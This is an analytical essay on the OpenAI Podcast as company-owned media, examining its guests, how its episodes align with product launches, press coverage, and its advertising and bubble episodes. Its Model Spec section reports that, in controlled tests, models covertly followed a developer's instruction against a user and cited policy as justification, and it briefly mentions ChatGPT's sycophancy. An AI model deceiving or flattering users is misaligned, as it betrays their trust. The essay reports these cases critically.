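# The OpenAI Podcast as company media: how it has been received

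## What the OpenAI Podcast is, who appears on it and when episodes come out

The OpenAI Podcast is an interview show about artificial intelligence. OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, makes and publishes it. Andrew Mayne, a former OpenAI employee, conducts the interviews. A one-minute trailer came out on 13 June 2025, and the first full episode, with OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, followed on 18 June. As of 19 November 2026, the latest episode on OpenAI's hosting page for the show was number 22.

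The OpenAI Podcast can be publicity, a useful record of what people at a powerful company think, or both. To judge which, it helps to know how others have received it, who controls it, who gets invited, and what the company is launching when an episode comes out.

OpenAI introduced the podcast as "honest, long-form conversations" with people who build technology "from inside OpenAI". The show's Apple Podcasts entry has a slightly broader description, "the people building with and working at OpenAI", and lists OpenAI as creator and copyright holder. Most episodes have one or two guests, and each has a list of timed chapters. Play Podcasts' *OpenAI Podcast*, a directory page from June 2026, gives a median length of 42 minutes. The shortest episode, on advertising in ChatGPT, lasts under 26 minutes, and the longest, on the company's web browser, lasts 74 minutes.

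None of the public listings includes a figure for downloads or views, so it is unclear how many people listen. My Podcast Data's *OpenAI Podcast* lists chart positions for a few days in late July 2025, when only three full episodes were out. On 28 July the show ranked 51st among technology podcasts on Apple's American chart and 18th on its British one; on Spotify it ranked 32nd and 42nd respectively. These positions only rank the show against others, and they date from the first weeks after a well-publicised launch, so they can't be used to estimate the current audience.

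### Who controls the show, and who hosts it

The podcast is owned media, meaning a programme, site or channel that an organisation controls and uses to speak directly to the public. Because OpenAI develops advanced AI models, the podcast is also lab-owned media, a narrower class that includes the shows and videos of OpenAI's competitors. In an independent interview, by contrast, the guest's organisation neither pays nor controls the host or the publisher. A newspaper that interviews Altman for its podcast decides what to ask and what to broadcast, whereas OpenAI owns the recording when he talks to Mayne.

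The owner of a show can cut an answer or shelve an episode without listeners knowing. OpenAI does not say in its descriptions of the podcast who picks the guests and questions, or whether Mayne needs approval for either. Ownership does not determine how good a conversation is, since a company's host can raise awkward subjects and many independent hosts are soft on their guests.

Mayne is an unusual choice for a corporate host. According to the biography *About Andrew Mayne*, he was OpenAI's first prompt engineer (someone who words instructions to get the desired results from a language model) and contributed to GPT-3, GPT-4 and ChatGPT. He is also a bestselling thriller writer and a professional magician who has swum with great white sharks for a Discovery Channel special. On his blog, Mayne recalls joining OpenAI as an engineer on its Applied team and later moving into a hybrid role as the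 company's "science communicator". He can therefore follow technical answers, and he already had experience explaining OpenAI's work to the public.

His writing since then has been enthusiastic. Three days after the launch of Sora, OpenAI's video app, he called it "the ChatGPT moment for generative video", and he wrote that the company's 2025 developer conference had shown "the next chapter of software". Several older posts dispute research papers that reported weaknesses in language models. One paper, on a test called GSM-Symbolic, reported critical limits in how models reason about mathematics, and Mayne replied that a simple change of prompt could improve the results dramatically. He also wrote a post about his Episode 6 conversation on a new OpenAI coding model.

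He also has business interests in AI. He founded Interdimensional, a firm that helps companies use the technology. Private Equity International's investor directory entry *Zero Shot* lists him as one of four general partners who run the venture fund of that name. Fifth Era's newsletter *Meet Our AI Partners* counts the fund among eight "pure-play AI venture funds"; Fifth Era is an investment firm that has committed money to Zero Shot. A second podcast, Dog and Pony Show Audio Productions' *The Attention Mechanism with Andrew Mayne*, has run since 2024 and has a different host, Justin Robert Young.

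Mayne advises companies on AI and invests in AI start-ups, so he stands to gain from public confidence in AI, whatever his terms with OpenAI may be. Only the recordings could show whether this has ever led him to ask a softer question. Listeners would still want to know about these interests, but the show's description on Apple Podcasts includes nothing about him beyond his name.

### Who gets invited

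The fullest public record of the show is My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast OpenAI Podcast*, which has dates, guests and chapters for the trailer and the first 20 episodes. OpenAI's hosting page supplies the guests and chapters for the last two. (Some directories count the trailer, so their totals run one higher.)

Four of the first 21 episodes had guests from outside the company. Episode 4, on education, featured two college students, Yabsera and Alaap. Episode 7, recorded live at OpenAI's developer conference, DevDay, featured people from four companies that build products with AI: SchoolAI, Jam.dev, the health-care firm Abridge and the coding firm Cursor. In Episode 8, Hock Tan and Charlie Kawwas of the chip company Broadcom appeared with Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Episode 12 featured the investor Vinod Khosla alongside OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah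 Friar. Episode 22 also had an outside guest, RaceTek Systems co-founder Chase Holden, who used ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex to build a company that analyses motor-racing data.

Episode 10, on science, has a chapter of just under four minutes called "A fusion physicist shows what GPT-5 can do", but it is unclear from the listing whether the physicist took part or the two OpenAI guests described the work. Counting that episode would bring the total to six of 22.

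The listings include 34 guests from OpenAI and ten from outside the company. Two of the OpenAI guests, Altman and Brockman, appeared twice. Four of the ten outsiders appeared in the DevDay episode, the only one without a guest from OpenAI.

All ten outside guests appeared as users, builders, business partners or investors. None appeared as a critic, a journalist or a safety researcher from another institution. Holden came closest to being a journalist, having hosted a podcast about NASCAR before starting the business, but he appeared as a founder and satisfied user. The students tried Study Mode, ChatGPT's tutoring feature, during their episode. Broadcom had just become a partner in OpenAI's chip plans.

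This is roughly what OpenAI said it would do. A show about the people "building with and working at" a company has no obvious place for its opponents, so it would be odd to fault the podcast for leaving them out. The word "honest" is more open to question, because colleagues and partners can speak sincerely and still omit whatever none of them has reason to bring up.

OpenAI also features outsiders in the Forum, a separate series of recorded events with a broader range of speakers than the podcast. In November 2026 it published a Forum discussion of AI in medical education with a vice president of Mahidol University in Thailand and an official of the World Health Organization. An OpenAI employee moderated the discussion, so it is also owned media. Forum events should not be counted as part of the podcast.

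The guests from OpenAI have become less senior over time. Seven of the first 12 episodes featured a co-founder or someone with "chief" in their title: Altman, Brockman, Friar, chief research officer Mark Chen, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, chief operating officer Brad Lightcap and chief economist Ronnie Chatterji. Nobody of that rank has appeared since Friar's episode in January 2026. The company's guests since then have been researchers, engineers, product leads and team heads, such as Tejal Patwardhan, who leads the group that measures what OpenAI's newest models can do. The later episodes therefore have less from the company's leaders on strategy than those of the first seven months, and more from people describing their own technical work.

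### When episodes come out

OpenAI released the first five episodes about two weeks apart. After that, the gaps ranged from five days to seven weeks. Over the first year, an episode came out about every 18 days on average, and OpenAI had released 21 by 16 June 2026. By 19 November, five months later, it had released only one more.

The uneven spacing of episodes makes more sense when compared with the company's calendar. The five-day gap, for instance, is between the episodes that accompanied DevDay and the Broadcom deal. The table matches six episodes with the events they accompanied. My Podcast Data gives dates for the episodes but not the launches, so the last column gives the wording that connects the two.

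| Episode | Released | Launch, event or deal | Wording in the listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 September 2025 | GPT-5-Codex, a coding model | Chapter: "Launching GPT-5 Codex and the road to multi-agent systems" |
| 7 | 8 October 2025 | DevDay | Title: "Live from DevDay" |
| 8 | 13 October 2025 | Partnership with Broadcom on chips | First chapter: "Announcing the partnership" |
| 9 | 13 November 2025 | ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser | First chapter: "What is Atlas?" |
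| 13 | 9 February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT | Chapter: "Who will see ads" |
| 16 | 16 April 2026 | AI models for the life sciences | First chapter: "Introducing the Life Sciences model series" |

The connection is closest for Episode 8, which is part of the announcement because it opens by announcing a deal and features executives from both companies. Episode 6 comes close, since Mayne described the conversation as being about the new model's release. The Atlas episode has the loosest connection of the six. Its listing reads more like an engineering retrospective, with long chapters on why browsers are hard to build and on the choice of Chromium, the open-source code underlying Atlas.

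The listings for seven more episodes feature a particular product, paper, partnership or result: Study Mode (episode 4), a research paper on AI in science (10), the GPT-5.1 model (11), a networking protocol for supercomputers (18), an image generator (19), the disproof of a conjecture posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (20) and a collaboration with the Chip Ganassi Racing team (22). OpenAI also promotes the racing collaboration on a separate page, where it quotes Joyce Ruffell, a researcher who also appears on the podcast, and shows a driver celebrating in an OpenAI-branded suit.

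That makes 13 of the 22 episodes. The other nine cover broader subjects, including jobs, health care, mathematics and the meaning of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

Some of this timing has an innocent explanation, because engineers can talk freely about a product only once it is public, and listeners are most curious about it then. A release date near a launch is weak evidence about what anyone said in the episode, but better evidence about planning. Since more than half the episodes have something new from the company to discuss, the podcast serves at least partly as part of OpenAI's communications.

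### Safety and model behaviour in the chapter lists

Five of the 22 episodes have at least one chapter that is plainly about safety or how models should behave. Episode 2 has three, including one on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users. Episode 5 has a chapter that covers medicine, safety and alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Episode 11 is about the personality of GPT-5.1, and Episode 15 is about the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should act. Episode 16 has about six minutes on biological risk and safeguards.

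Two more are borderline. Episode 6 has a chapter on "Security and the 2030 outlook", and Episode 13, which is about advertising, has one on guardrails for sensitive conversations. Including them brings the count to seven.

The total also depends on how broadly one defines "safety". Episodes 11 and 15, which cover model behaviour, together last 66 minutes. Four chapters have titles that mention safety, alignment or biological risk, and going by the timestamps, they add up to a little under 14 minutes in about sixteen and a half hours of podcast. Guests may well discuss safety under other headings. Patwardhan's episode on testing new models would be a natural place for it, though its chapter list doesn't mention the subject.

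OpenAI evidently does not mind listeners knowing that the podcast covers awkward subjects. The chapter lists include the New York Times lawsuit (Episode 1), cheating and "the great brain rot debate" (4), the comparison with the dot-com bubble (12) and "Skepticism about ads" (13).

A list of chapter titles doesn't show how Mayne asked the question, whether he came back to it after a vague answer, or what the guest conceded. The chapter on scepticism about advertising lasts just under three minutes, which is long enough for either a sharp objection and a frank reply or a friendly prompt and a prepared line. A revealing remark could also come in a chapter with a bland title such as "Final thoughts".

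## How journalists and researchers have used the podcast as a source

Journalists have used the podcast much as they use speeches and press releases, to quote the people who run OpenAI. It is a primary source for what those people said, but it does not prove that their claims are true.

### Altman's remark about trust

In the first episode, on 18 June 2025, Altman said that people have "a very high degree of trust in ChatGPT". He called this interesting because AI hallucinates, or produces false statements that sound right. "It should be the tech that you don't trust that much," he added. Within two weeks, news sites in India and the United States had run headlines about his remarks.

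The remark seems to come from Altman's answer on whether ChatGPT would ever carry advertising. The chapter list in OpenAI's *Sam Altman on AGI, GPT-5, and what’s next* puts that question just after the 16-minute mark, and BriefRead's *Sam Altman on AGI, GPT-5, and what’s next*, a machine-written summary, mentions users' trust under the same heading. NDTV's *Don't Trust That Much* follows the quotation with Altman's view that selling influence over ChatGPT's answers would destroy that trust. There, he was describing users' trust as something OpenAI could lose, and he mentioned ChatGPT's unreliability in passing.

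NDTV included enough of the conversation for readers to see this, although it too presented the remark as a warning to users. It also noted that Altman had earlier admitted that updates had made ChatGPT sycophantic and "annoying". VegOut's *Sam Altman says “don’t trust ChatGPT—it hallucinates”* used the quotation to introduce advice on working around hallucinations. Benzinga's *Sam Altman Warns Users Not To Blindly Trust ChatGPT* mostly repeated the quotation, and Telecom Live's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman asks users not to trust ChatGPT ‘much’* consists of it and a few lines of paraphrase. India.com's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman makes shocking claims, asks users not to trust* (2025) padded it out with Altman's views on hardware, which came from a different podcast.

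Outlets changed Altman's wording as the story spread. He had called users' trust "interesting". Benzinga wrote of his "astonishment", Barchart described him as shocked in the headline *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Shocked ‘People Have a High Degree of Trust’* (2025), and India.com's headline later called the claims themselves shocking. Barchart's headline also cut "that much" from the end of the quotation, which removed the qualification, though the article includes the full sentence. VegOut's headline puts "don't trust ChatGPT" in quotation marks, as if Altman had said exactly that. Casawi's *OpenAI CEO Questions ChatGPT Reliability* misquotes him as describing "an extremely high level of trust", perhaps because someone had translated the sentence into another language and back.

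Telecom Live reversed the meaning, reporting that Altman had noted "that AI is infallible". Benzinga wrote "far from infallible" near the same phrase about "misleading or false content", so someone may have dropped "far from" while rewriting. The misreporting did little harm, since most of the articles also included the original quotation, but it is a good reason to cite the recording rather than the coverage. There is no sign that researchers have quoted the remark in papers.

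On the day the episode came out, the press focused mainly on Altman's remarks about babies. TechCrunch's report, *'Kid-pilled' Sam Altman 'constantly' asked ChatGPT questions about his newborn* (Silberling, 2025), led with his experience as a new father. PC Gamer then mocked him for it in *OpenAI supremo Sam Altman says he 'doesn't know how'*, which drew on TechCrunch's article.

On the podcast, Altman predicted that children would grow up "vastly more capable", but conceded that some people would form problematic relationships with AI. In *OpenAI CEO says his kids will ‘never be smarter than AI’*, Freedman (2025) paired these remarks with a warning from Ying Xu, a Harvard education researcher, that AI could hinder children's language and social development. Freedman also cited the nonprofit Common Sense Media, which had urged that no one under 18 use such chatbots.

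On the podcast, Mayne told Altman about a parent who let ChatGPT's voice mode take over a small child's long conversation about Thomas the Tank Engine, and Altman replied that kids love voice mode. TechRadar's *‘My kids will never be smarter than AI’* pointed out that OpenAI's own guidelines say ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13. TechRadar called Mayne's question about parenting "softball", but its writer objected to much of Altman's answer.

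Tom's Guide's *OpenAI has started a new podcast*, based on the first two episodes, gave the show its most generous assessment, calling them "the closest link we have to the inner thoughts of OpenAI". The best evidence for this is in the second episode, where Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, and Mark Chen described details of the chatbot's launch that outsiders could hardly have learned except from the team. OpenAI nearly called it just "Chat". The night before release, it gave acceptable answers to only five of ten test questions, and the team was split over whether to go ahead. When the numbers came in, the team thought its metrics were broken.

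The link was less close on other subjects. Tom's Guide itself wrote that Altman had "parroted" what was already public about the timing of GPT-5. It also took Altman's caution about ads as a sign that ChatGPT would remain free of them for now, but by February 2026 OpenAI was using the same podcast to explain its advertising. "Closest" fairly describes the access, at least in mid-2025, but guests on a company's show choose which thoughts to share.

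### The Broadcom deal

Mayne opened the Broadcom episode, on 13 October 2025, by saying that he was excited "to be breaking some news". OpenAI and Broadcom planned to deploy 10 gigawatts of custom AI accelerators, chips specialised for running AI models. (The industry measures such projects by the power they draw, and one gigawatt is roughly the capacity of a conventional nuclear power plant.)

OpenAI (2025) ended its written announcement by telling readers to listen to the episode, *OpenAI x Broadcom*. Broadcom (2025) gave its shareholders the same advice in a press release, directing anyone who wanted more information to the podcast's web page. The transcript site CEO Interviews lists about 99,000 YouTube views for the episode, one of the few audience figures available for the show.

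Reporters treated OpenAI's podcast episode with Broadcom like a press conference. Newsio's *Broadcom stock pops 9% on OpenAI custom chip deal* (2025), a repost of CNBC's report, takes nearly all its quotations from the episode. Bass and Ghaffary's *OpenAI-Broadcom agreement sends shares of chipmaker soaring* (2025), a Bloomberg story that Fortune carried, quotes all four guests. It attributes the remarks by Altman and Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, to the podcast. It does not do so for Brockman's line that 10 gigawatts is "a drop in the bucket" or for a comparison with the railways by Charlie Kawwas, the president of Broadcom's semiconductor business, though both are in the episode. Readers could easily take these two remarks for answers to a journalist, but only OpenAI's host asked questions.

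CNBC's report and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI partners with Broadcom to deploy 10 gigawatts of AI hardware* (2025) both used Brockman's statement in the episode that OpenAI had used its own models to help design the chip and had achieved "massive area reductions", meaning that parts of the chip took up less space. Both left out an important qualification he added moments later in the same answer. He said he didn't think any of the optimisations were ones "that human designers couldn't have come up with". The experts usually had them on their lists already and would have needed another month to reach them. Brockman had described a useful saving of time, but readers got something closer to a machine outdoing its designers, which was a stronger claim than he had made on the company's own show.

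The reporters had much more to add on the business side. Mayne asked roughly a dozen questions, including how the companies came to work together, what 10 gigawatts means, why OpenAI was designing chips now and when the first ones would arrive. None was about price or financing. The table compares the episode with other material from the same day.

| Subject | In Episode 8 | Elsewhere on 13 October 2025 |
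|---|---|---|
| Agreements | Altman announces a partnership after 18 months of joint work | OpenAI and Broadcom: existing agreements on developing and supplying the chips, and a signed term sheet for the racks |
| Cost | Not discussed | Bass and Ghaffary: over $350 billion for 10 gigawatts of chips at current prices; Broadcom's price unclear |
| Financing | Altman says that the industry sees the build-out as "a very good bet" | Bass and Ghaffary: OpenAI is burning cash, and a spokesperson declined to comment on how it will pay |
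| Risks | Brockman calls the work involved "astronomical" | Broadcom: a long cautionary note covering customer demand, suppliers and debt |

A term sheet sets out the main terms of a deal, usually before the parties sign a full contract. Listeners to the episode heard what the companies would build and when, but not that the companies had only a term sheet for deploying the racks at that point.

The podcast also did not address who had placed a $10 billion order with Broadcom, a question investors had been asking for a month. Broadcom had disclosed the order in September without naming the customer, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI widely thought to be Broadcom's mystery $10 billion custom AI processor* reported the widespread suspicion that it was OpenAI. Kawwas, who could have answered the question, spoke at length in the episode about chip stacking and optical networking, but Mayne never asked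 him about the order and none of the guests mentioned it.

That same Monday, Kawwas and Brockman appeared together on CNBC, where Kawwas said that OpenAI was not the customer, according to a CNBC story reposted by Newsio as *Broadcom’s chip president says mystery $10 billion customer isn’t OpenAI* (2025). *Broadcom stock (AVGO) soars after announcing custom AI chip deal with OpenAI* (Çıtak, 2025) quotes him more fully, joking that he would love to take a $10 billion purchase order from "my good friend Greg", who "has not given me that PO yet".

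Kawwas's denial implied that Broadcom had another very large customer and showed that the new partnership did not yet include an order of that kind. It contradicted Bass and Ghaffary, who wrote that the deal confirmed the arrangement Tan had hinted at in September and that people familiar with the matter had identified the customer as OpenAI. The denial also changed how specialists read the news. In *Broadcom Goes Wide With AI Systems And Takes On The ODMs*, a trade analysis from The Next Platform, the writer describes paying little attention to the announcement until word of Kawwas's answer came over the radio.

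Two of the podcast's four guests discussed the same deal on television the same day, which makes the comparison unusually direct. But it is only one case, and it doesn't show why the subject didn't come up in the podcast. A conversation recorded for a general audience might well skip a puzzle about Broadcom's order book. Still, anyone who followed Broadcom's suggestion to go to the podcast for more information would have missed one of the most newsworthy facts of the day.

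### The Model Spec episode

Episode 15, from 25 March 2026, is more technical. Mayne's guest was Jason Wolfe, a researcher on OpenAI's alignment team who helped write the Model Spec. The account below relies on StationLM's *Inside the Model Spec* (2026), a machine-generated transcript that misspells several names, including Wolfe's.

Wolfe began by saying that the document, which runs to about 100 pages, is mainly meant to tell people how OpenAI's models should behave, and that teaching the models is secondary. He said OpenAI never words a passage just to make it work better in training.

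The Spec handles conflicting instructions through what OpenAI calls the chain of command. A model should put OpenAI's instructions above those of a developer (such as a business that builds a product on the model), and the developer's above the user's. Users would have very little say if this rule applied to everything, so OpenAI gives each policy its own level of authority and tries to place as many as it can below the user's instructions. Defaults for tone and style are at this lowest level, so anyone can change them. The few policies at the top, which nobody can override, are basically all about safety.

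Wolfe's most interesting disclosure was that a rule in the Spec had an effect its writers had not foreseen. Earlier versions required models to keep developers' instructions confidential by default, just as a customer service agent wouldn't read the staff manual to a caller. Models also had to follow those instructions. In controlled tests, the combination could lead a model to covertly pursue the developer's instruction when it conflicted with the user's, and to cite OpenAI's policies as justification. Wolfe said this had not happened in deployed products. OpenAI has since revised the Spec to rank honesty above confidentiality.

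Mayne also asked what happens when a model's behaviour and the Spec disagree. Wolfe described the Spec as a "north star" that is often ahead of the current models. If a model breaks a rule and the result looks good, OpenAI may change the rule, but more often it adjusts the training. He also said that changes to training can come first, and researchers then check that the Spec still describes what they intend.

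OpenAI's competitor Anthropic has a comparable document, which it calls a constitution. Wolfe thought the two would lead to the same behaviour in most cases, more often than people suppose. He thought the main difference was that Anthropic wrote its text to teach its model, Claude, about its own identity and place in the world, whereas the Spec is a public description that people can check behaviour against. He saw room for both. His comments are good evidence of how someone who helped write the Spec sees a rival's approach, but Anthropic's own text is a better source for what Anthropic intends.

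There is no sign that safety researchers have cited the episode for any of this. They would be most likely to cite it for the confidentiality problem, an example of a company's rules giving a model grounds to deceive. But the Spec itself is public and a better source, as is *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a written account that OpenAI published on the day of the episode. Close readers tend to use the Spec. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz worked from the text of an earlier version for his long analysis, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, and counted five levels in the chain of command, a finer division than the three parties in Wolfe's spoken summary. His post predates the episode, so it isn't evidence of how the episode was received.

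### What a recording can establish

The podcast is most useful as a record of who said what, and when. Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI would finish the year with a little over 2 gigawatts of computing capacity and that recent partnerships would take it close to 30. Because these figures are dated and come from the chief executive, anyone can compare them with what OpenAI later builds. CNBC counted roughly 33 gigawatts of commitments announced in the previous three weeks, which suggests that Altman was describing the company's plans accurately. More quotations would not show whether OpenAI can pay for those plans.

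Wolfe's claims about the models need the same care. He told Mayne that OpenAI's tests show its models becoming "more and more aligned" with the Spec, and that the models are "very honest" in their chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. He gave no figures for either claim, and Mayne didn't ask for any. A researcher can cite the episode to show that a member of OpenAI's alignment team believed these claims in March 2026, but would need the test results to show that they were true. Even those results would apply only to the models of the time.

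Omissions are harder to deal with than doubtful claims, because a listener can check a claim but has no way of noticing a missing fact. The Broadcom episode contains no hint of the $10 billion order, which came out only in a different interview.

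## The charge that the podcast avoids hard questions and promotes OpenAI's business

Few people have criticised the podcast itself. OpenAI's many critics write about its products, finances and leaders, and rarely mention the show.

Two days after the first episode, Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly round-up, *AI #121 Part 2* (2025), covered two podcasts on which Altman had just appeared, one hosted by his brother Jack and the other by Mayne. Mowshowitz called them "the ultimate friendly interviews". He wrote that Mayne's "feels like PR" and that readers could safely skip it, but he didn't elaborate. His much harsher remarks about Altman's honesty mainly concern the conversation with Jack.

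However, two of the claims he then listed do seem to come from Mayne's interview. One is that OpenAI might take a commission on purchases, and the other is that training a model on users' immediate preferences doesn't produce what is best for them in the long run. Although Mowshowitz had told people to skip the episode, he responded to the second claim by doubting that Altman appreciated what had gone wrong with that kind of training.

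Few other sources make this charge. TechRadar called one of Mayne's questions to Altman "softball". Stellar Moments' *The Thinking Behind Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), an unsigned summary of Episode 13, describes that conversation as "almost defensive in tone" and designed to get ahead of a backlash. These comments amount to a few sentences about two episodes, and there is no sign that anyone has reviewed the whole series. Some complaints that sound relevant are about something else. For example, the host of Retail Media Breakfast Club's *OpenAI Ads Inside ChatGPT* responds with some dismay to an interview with OpenAI's advertising lead, but is objecting to the ads.

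Critics may think the show too obviously promotional to be worth an article. Their silence doesn't settle whether the charge is fair, and the transcripts are a better test. A hard question is one whose frank answer could damage the company, and a good interviewer presses it if the guest evades. Episodes 12 and 13 are useful to check because both are about money. That also makes them the episodes where the charge is most likely to be true, so they can't represent the whole series.

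### Advertising in ChatGPT

In Episode 1 (June 2025), Altman told Mayne he was "not totally against" advertising. He objected to selling influence over ChatGPT's answers, but according to Barchart's *Sam Altman is open to ads on ChatGPT*, he thought affiliate links, a cut of purchases or ads outside the main conversation might be acceptable.

Kumar (2025), in *ChatGPT ads could be coming soon says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, heard "a cautious openness" in Altman's remark, while Tom's Guide heard a promise of no ads for now. Kumar's reading was better, since Altman had ruled out only paid changes to the answers. Search Engine Land contrasts the remark with an earlier one, "I kind of just don't like ads that much", and says his tone softened around this time. Anyone tracking his position on ads would have learned something from the episode.

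On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it planned to test ads (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). Episode 13 came out on 9 February, the day Axios reported the start of the tests in *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Mayne's guest was Asad Awan, one of the leaders of OpenAI's advertising work.

The machine-generated transcript of OpenAI's *The Thinking Behind Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) is a clear example of a product narrative, an account that presents a product and the reasons for it as its maker wants them seen. Awan said that ads would pay for higher usage limits for people on the free tier and on Go, a cheaper subscription. The model receives no information about the ad below its answer unless the user presses a button to ask about it. Advertisers never see conversations, and no ads appear in sensitive ones. When aims conflict, OpenAI puts users' trust first,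 then value to users, then value to advertisers, and revenue last. Awan's account matched what Altman had said eight months earlier on the central promise that payment won't change the answers.

About five and a half minutes in, Mayne asked a good question. He said it was easy at the start to promise to do things right, but asked whether in ten years, with "an entire division in charge of ad revenue", OpenAI might wonder if it needed to keep the model separate from the ads.

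Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the same day over a similar worry. She explained her reasons in a New York Times essay, which SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) summarises. Hitzig didn't object to ads as such and expected the first ones to follow OpenAI's principles, but she worried about later ones because the company was building an economic engine that "creates strong incentives to override its own rules". She cited the precedent of Facebook, which had once promised users control over their data and a vote on its policies. She thought the stakes were higher with ChatGPT because people confide in it about their health, relationships and religious beliefs, assuming that it has no agenda.

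Mayne had raised Hitzig's objection before she published it. Awan's reply lasted nearly two minutes. "Our business model is trust," he said. He argued that OpenAI "can't drift" because it wants to make personal assistants and devices that people will trust with their most important information, and so has too much to lose.

The argument has some force, because a company that sells a confidential assistant has a lot to lose by betraying its users. But Mayne had asked about a conflict between two incentives, and Awan described only one. Awan didn't explain why keeping users' trust would still take priority once thousands of advertisers were paying and a whole division depended on them. Mayne next asked which subscription tiers would have ads, not who outside OpenAI could check that the separation was still in place or what would happen if revenue fell short.

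Awan raised the subject again himself about ten minutes later, when Mayne asked how OpenAI decides which ads are appropriate. He said OpenAI had announced its principles and would judge product changes against an internal rubric to keep the safeguards from dissolving over time. Hitzig considered that sort of safeguard too weak. She wanted real oversight, "not a blog post of principles", or an independent trust or cooperative that would control users' data and have a legal duty to act in their interests. She also suggested that profits from one group of customers could pay for another's access, which would challenge Awan's claim that ads are the best way to reach everyone. No one in the episode discusses these alternatives.

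The chapter on scepticism about ads is gentler. Mayne said some people comment "no ads, no ads, no ads" whenever an episode comes out, and asked Awan to address them. Awan conceded that their suspicion of the industry was "not wrong" and that their privacy concerns were valid, which is franker than prepared lines usually are.

Mayne then observed that competitors had been "having a little bit of fun" with the idea, presumably referring to Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials, whose tagline was "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." After Awan answered, Mayne defended OpenAI himself, saying that refusing ads is easier for a company that doesn't serve hundreds of millions of free users. He had also argued OpenAI's side earlier, when he described talk of collusion between the ads and the model as an attempt at "spin".

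The most revealing answer came at the end, when Mayne asked how ads would work in ten years. Awan imagined that ChatGPT, having learned that he likes ramen, would search in the background and find him a vegan version he hadn't known about, in a marketplace where sellers could ask to reach people like him. Mayne said "Excellent" and thanked him for coming. It is hard to see where the model's advice would stop and the advertising begin in such a system, so Awan had described a plausible way for the separation between the two to break down.

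At least one gap in the episode did not favour OpenAI. Axios reported that users on the free and Go tiers could turn ads off if they accepted fewer free messages a day. When asked about controls, Awan talked about clearing one's data, switching off personalisation and paying for a higher tier, but he didn't mention this option. Mentioning it would have helped his case, so he may have forgotten it.

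Search Engine Land's *OpenAI details how ads will work in ChatGPT* passed the assurances on to online marketers, accurately summarizing what Awan called OpenAI's principles. Mayne had asked whether the promises would last but did not pursue the question.

### The case against a bubble

Episode 12, from 19 January 2026, is the closest the podcast has come to making a case for investing in OpenAI or financing its spending. Mayne's guests were Sarah Friar, who is responsible for funding OpenAI's computing, and Vinod Khosla, whom he introduced as a "legendary investor". About 18 minutes in, Mayne noted that Khosla was one of OpenAI's earliest backers. Listeners could therefore tell that both guests had a stake in OpenAI's success, but the episode included no one without such a stake.

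Friar's main evidence, in OpenAI's *State of the AI Industry* (2026), was that revenue had risen in step with computing capacity, which she summarized as "More compute, more revenue." The company ended 2023 with 200 megawatts and $2 billion in annual recurring revenue (roughly, current subscription income projected over a year). It ended 2024 with 600 megawatts and $6 billion, and 2025 with 2 gigawatts and a little over $20 billion.

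Each pair of figures works out at about $10 million in annual revenue per megawatt. Three data points can't show that capacity caused the revenue, since a growing number of users would push up both. The figures also leave out costs, so they don't show whether OpenAI makes or loses money as it grows. If the ratio held, the 30 gigawatts or so that Altman had described in Episode 8 would need to bring in about $300 billion a year, 15 times the level at the end of 2025. Mayne could have asked where that money would come from. He had called the scale of the spending "really hard to fathom", but he asked how OpenAI decides how much it needs.

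Friar acknowledged a "timing mismatch", in that she has to order capacity now for 2028, 2029 and 2030 or the data centres won't exist. About ten minutes later she defined a bubble as investing ahead of demand and said that OpenAI was, if anything, investing behind it, and Mayne didn't connect the two statements. They are compatible if she meant that OpenAI is short of capacity today. But the financial risk lies in the orders for later years, which by her own account have to come before the demand.

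Khosla proposed looking for a bubble in the number of API calls, the requests that other companies' software sends to AI models, rather than in share prices, which he argued reflect only fear and greed. He pointed out that internet traffic showed no bubble in the dot-com years, even as share prices rose and fell sharply. But if traffic kept growing while investors lost fortunes, growing use of AI wouldn't protect the people now paying for data centres. Khosla said he didn't much care what Wall Street did, but investors' willingness to keep paying matters to a finance chief ordering capacity four years ahead.

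Both guests blamed the press for the talk of a bubble, and Mayne didn't argue the other side. When he brought up the dot-com crash, he ended by asking Khosla whether his conviction came from the breadth of AI's uses, which gave Khosla an easy way to restate it. Later he told Friar that OpenAI seemed to be "very much winning" with consumers. According to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, Altman had already discussed the AI bubble in less comfortable company, on the record with reporters whom OpenAI had invited to dinner in the week after the launch of GPT-5.

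Episode 12 is still a useful source because Friar spoke openly about how OpenAI hopes to make money. One idea was to license its technology to drug companies and take a share of the sales if a drug succeeds. She presented this as a longer-term possibility that would align OpenAI's interests with its customers', and she announced no scheme. The obvious questions are how large the share would be, who would own the discovery, and whether a customer could pay for the software instead, but Khosla spoke next and the conversation moved on to demand for computing and then the dot-com bubble.

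She was just as direct about advertising. She said a faster image generator would attract more free users, which "creates more inventory for ultimately perhaps an ads platform". Inventory here means advertising space to sell. She described such options as ways to keep paying for computing. When Mayne raised the effect of ads on trust, she told him users would always get the model's best answer rather than one somebody had paid for.

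Three weeks later Awan told the same host, Mayne, that revenue came last in OpenAI's priorities. The earlier comments by Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, support Hitzig's phrase about an economic engine. They don't contradict Awan, since a company can need money badly and still keep its rules, but Mayne could have used them to ask him an excellent follow-up question.

### Subjects the show left out

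The show does discuss some failures. In Episode 2, Tom's Guide reports, Mark Chen explained that ChatGPT had become sycophantic because training on human feedback had inadvertently tilted it towards pleasing answers. Chen added that OpenAI had responded quickly. Jason Wolfe later described a comparable flaw in the Model Spec. Both men were discussing problems that OpenAI had already acknowledged and acted on, which are easier to talk about than an ongoing dispute.

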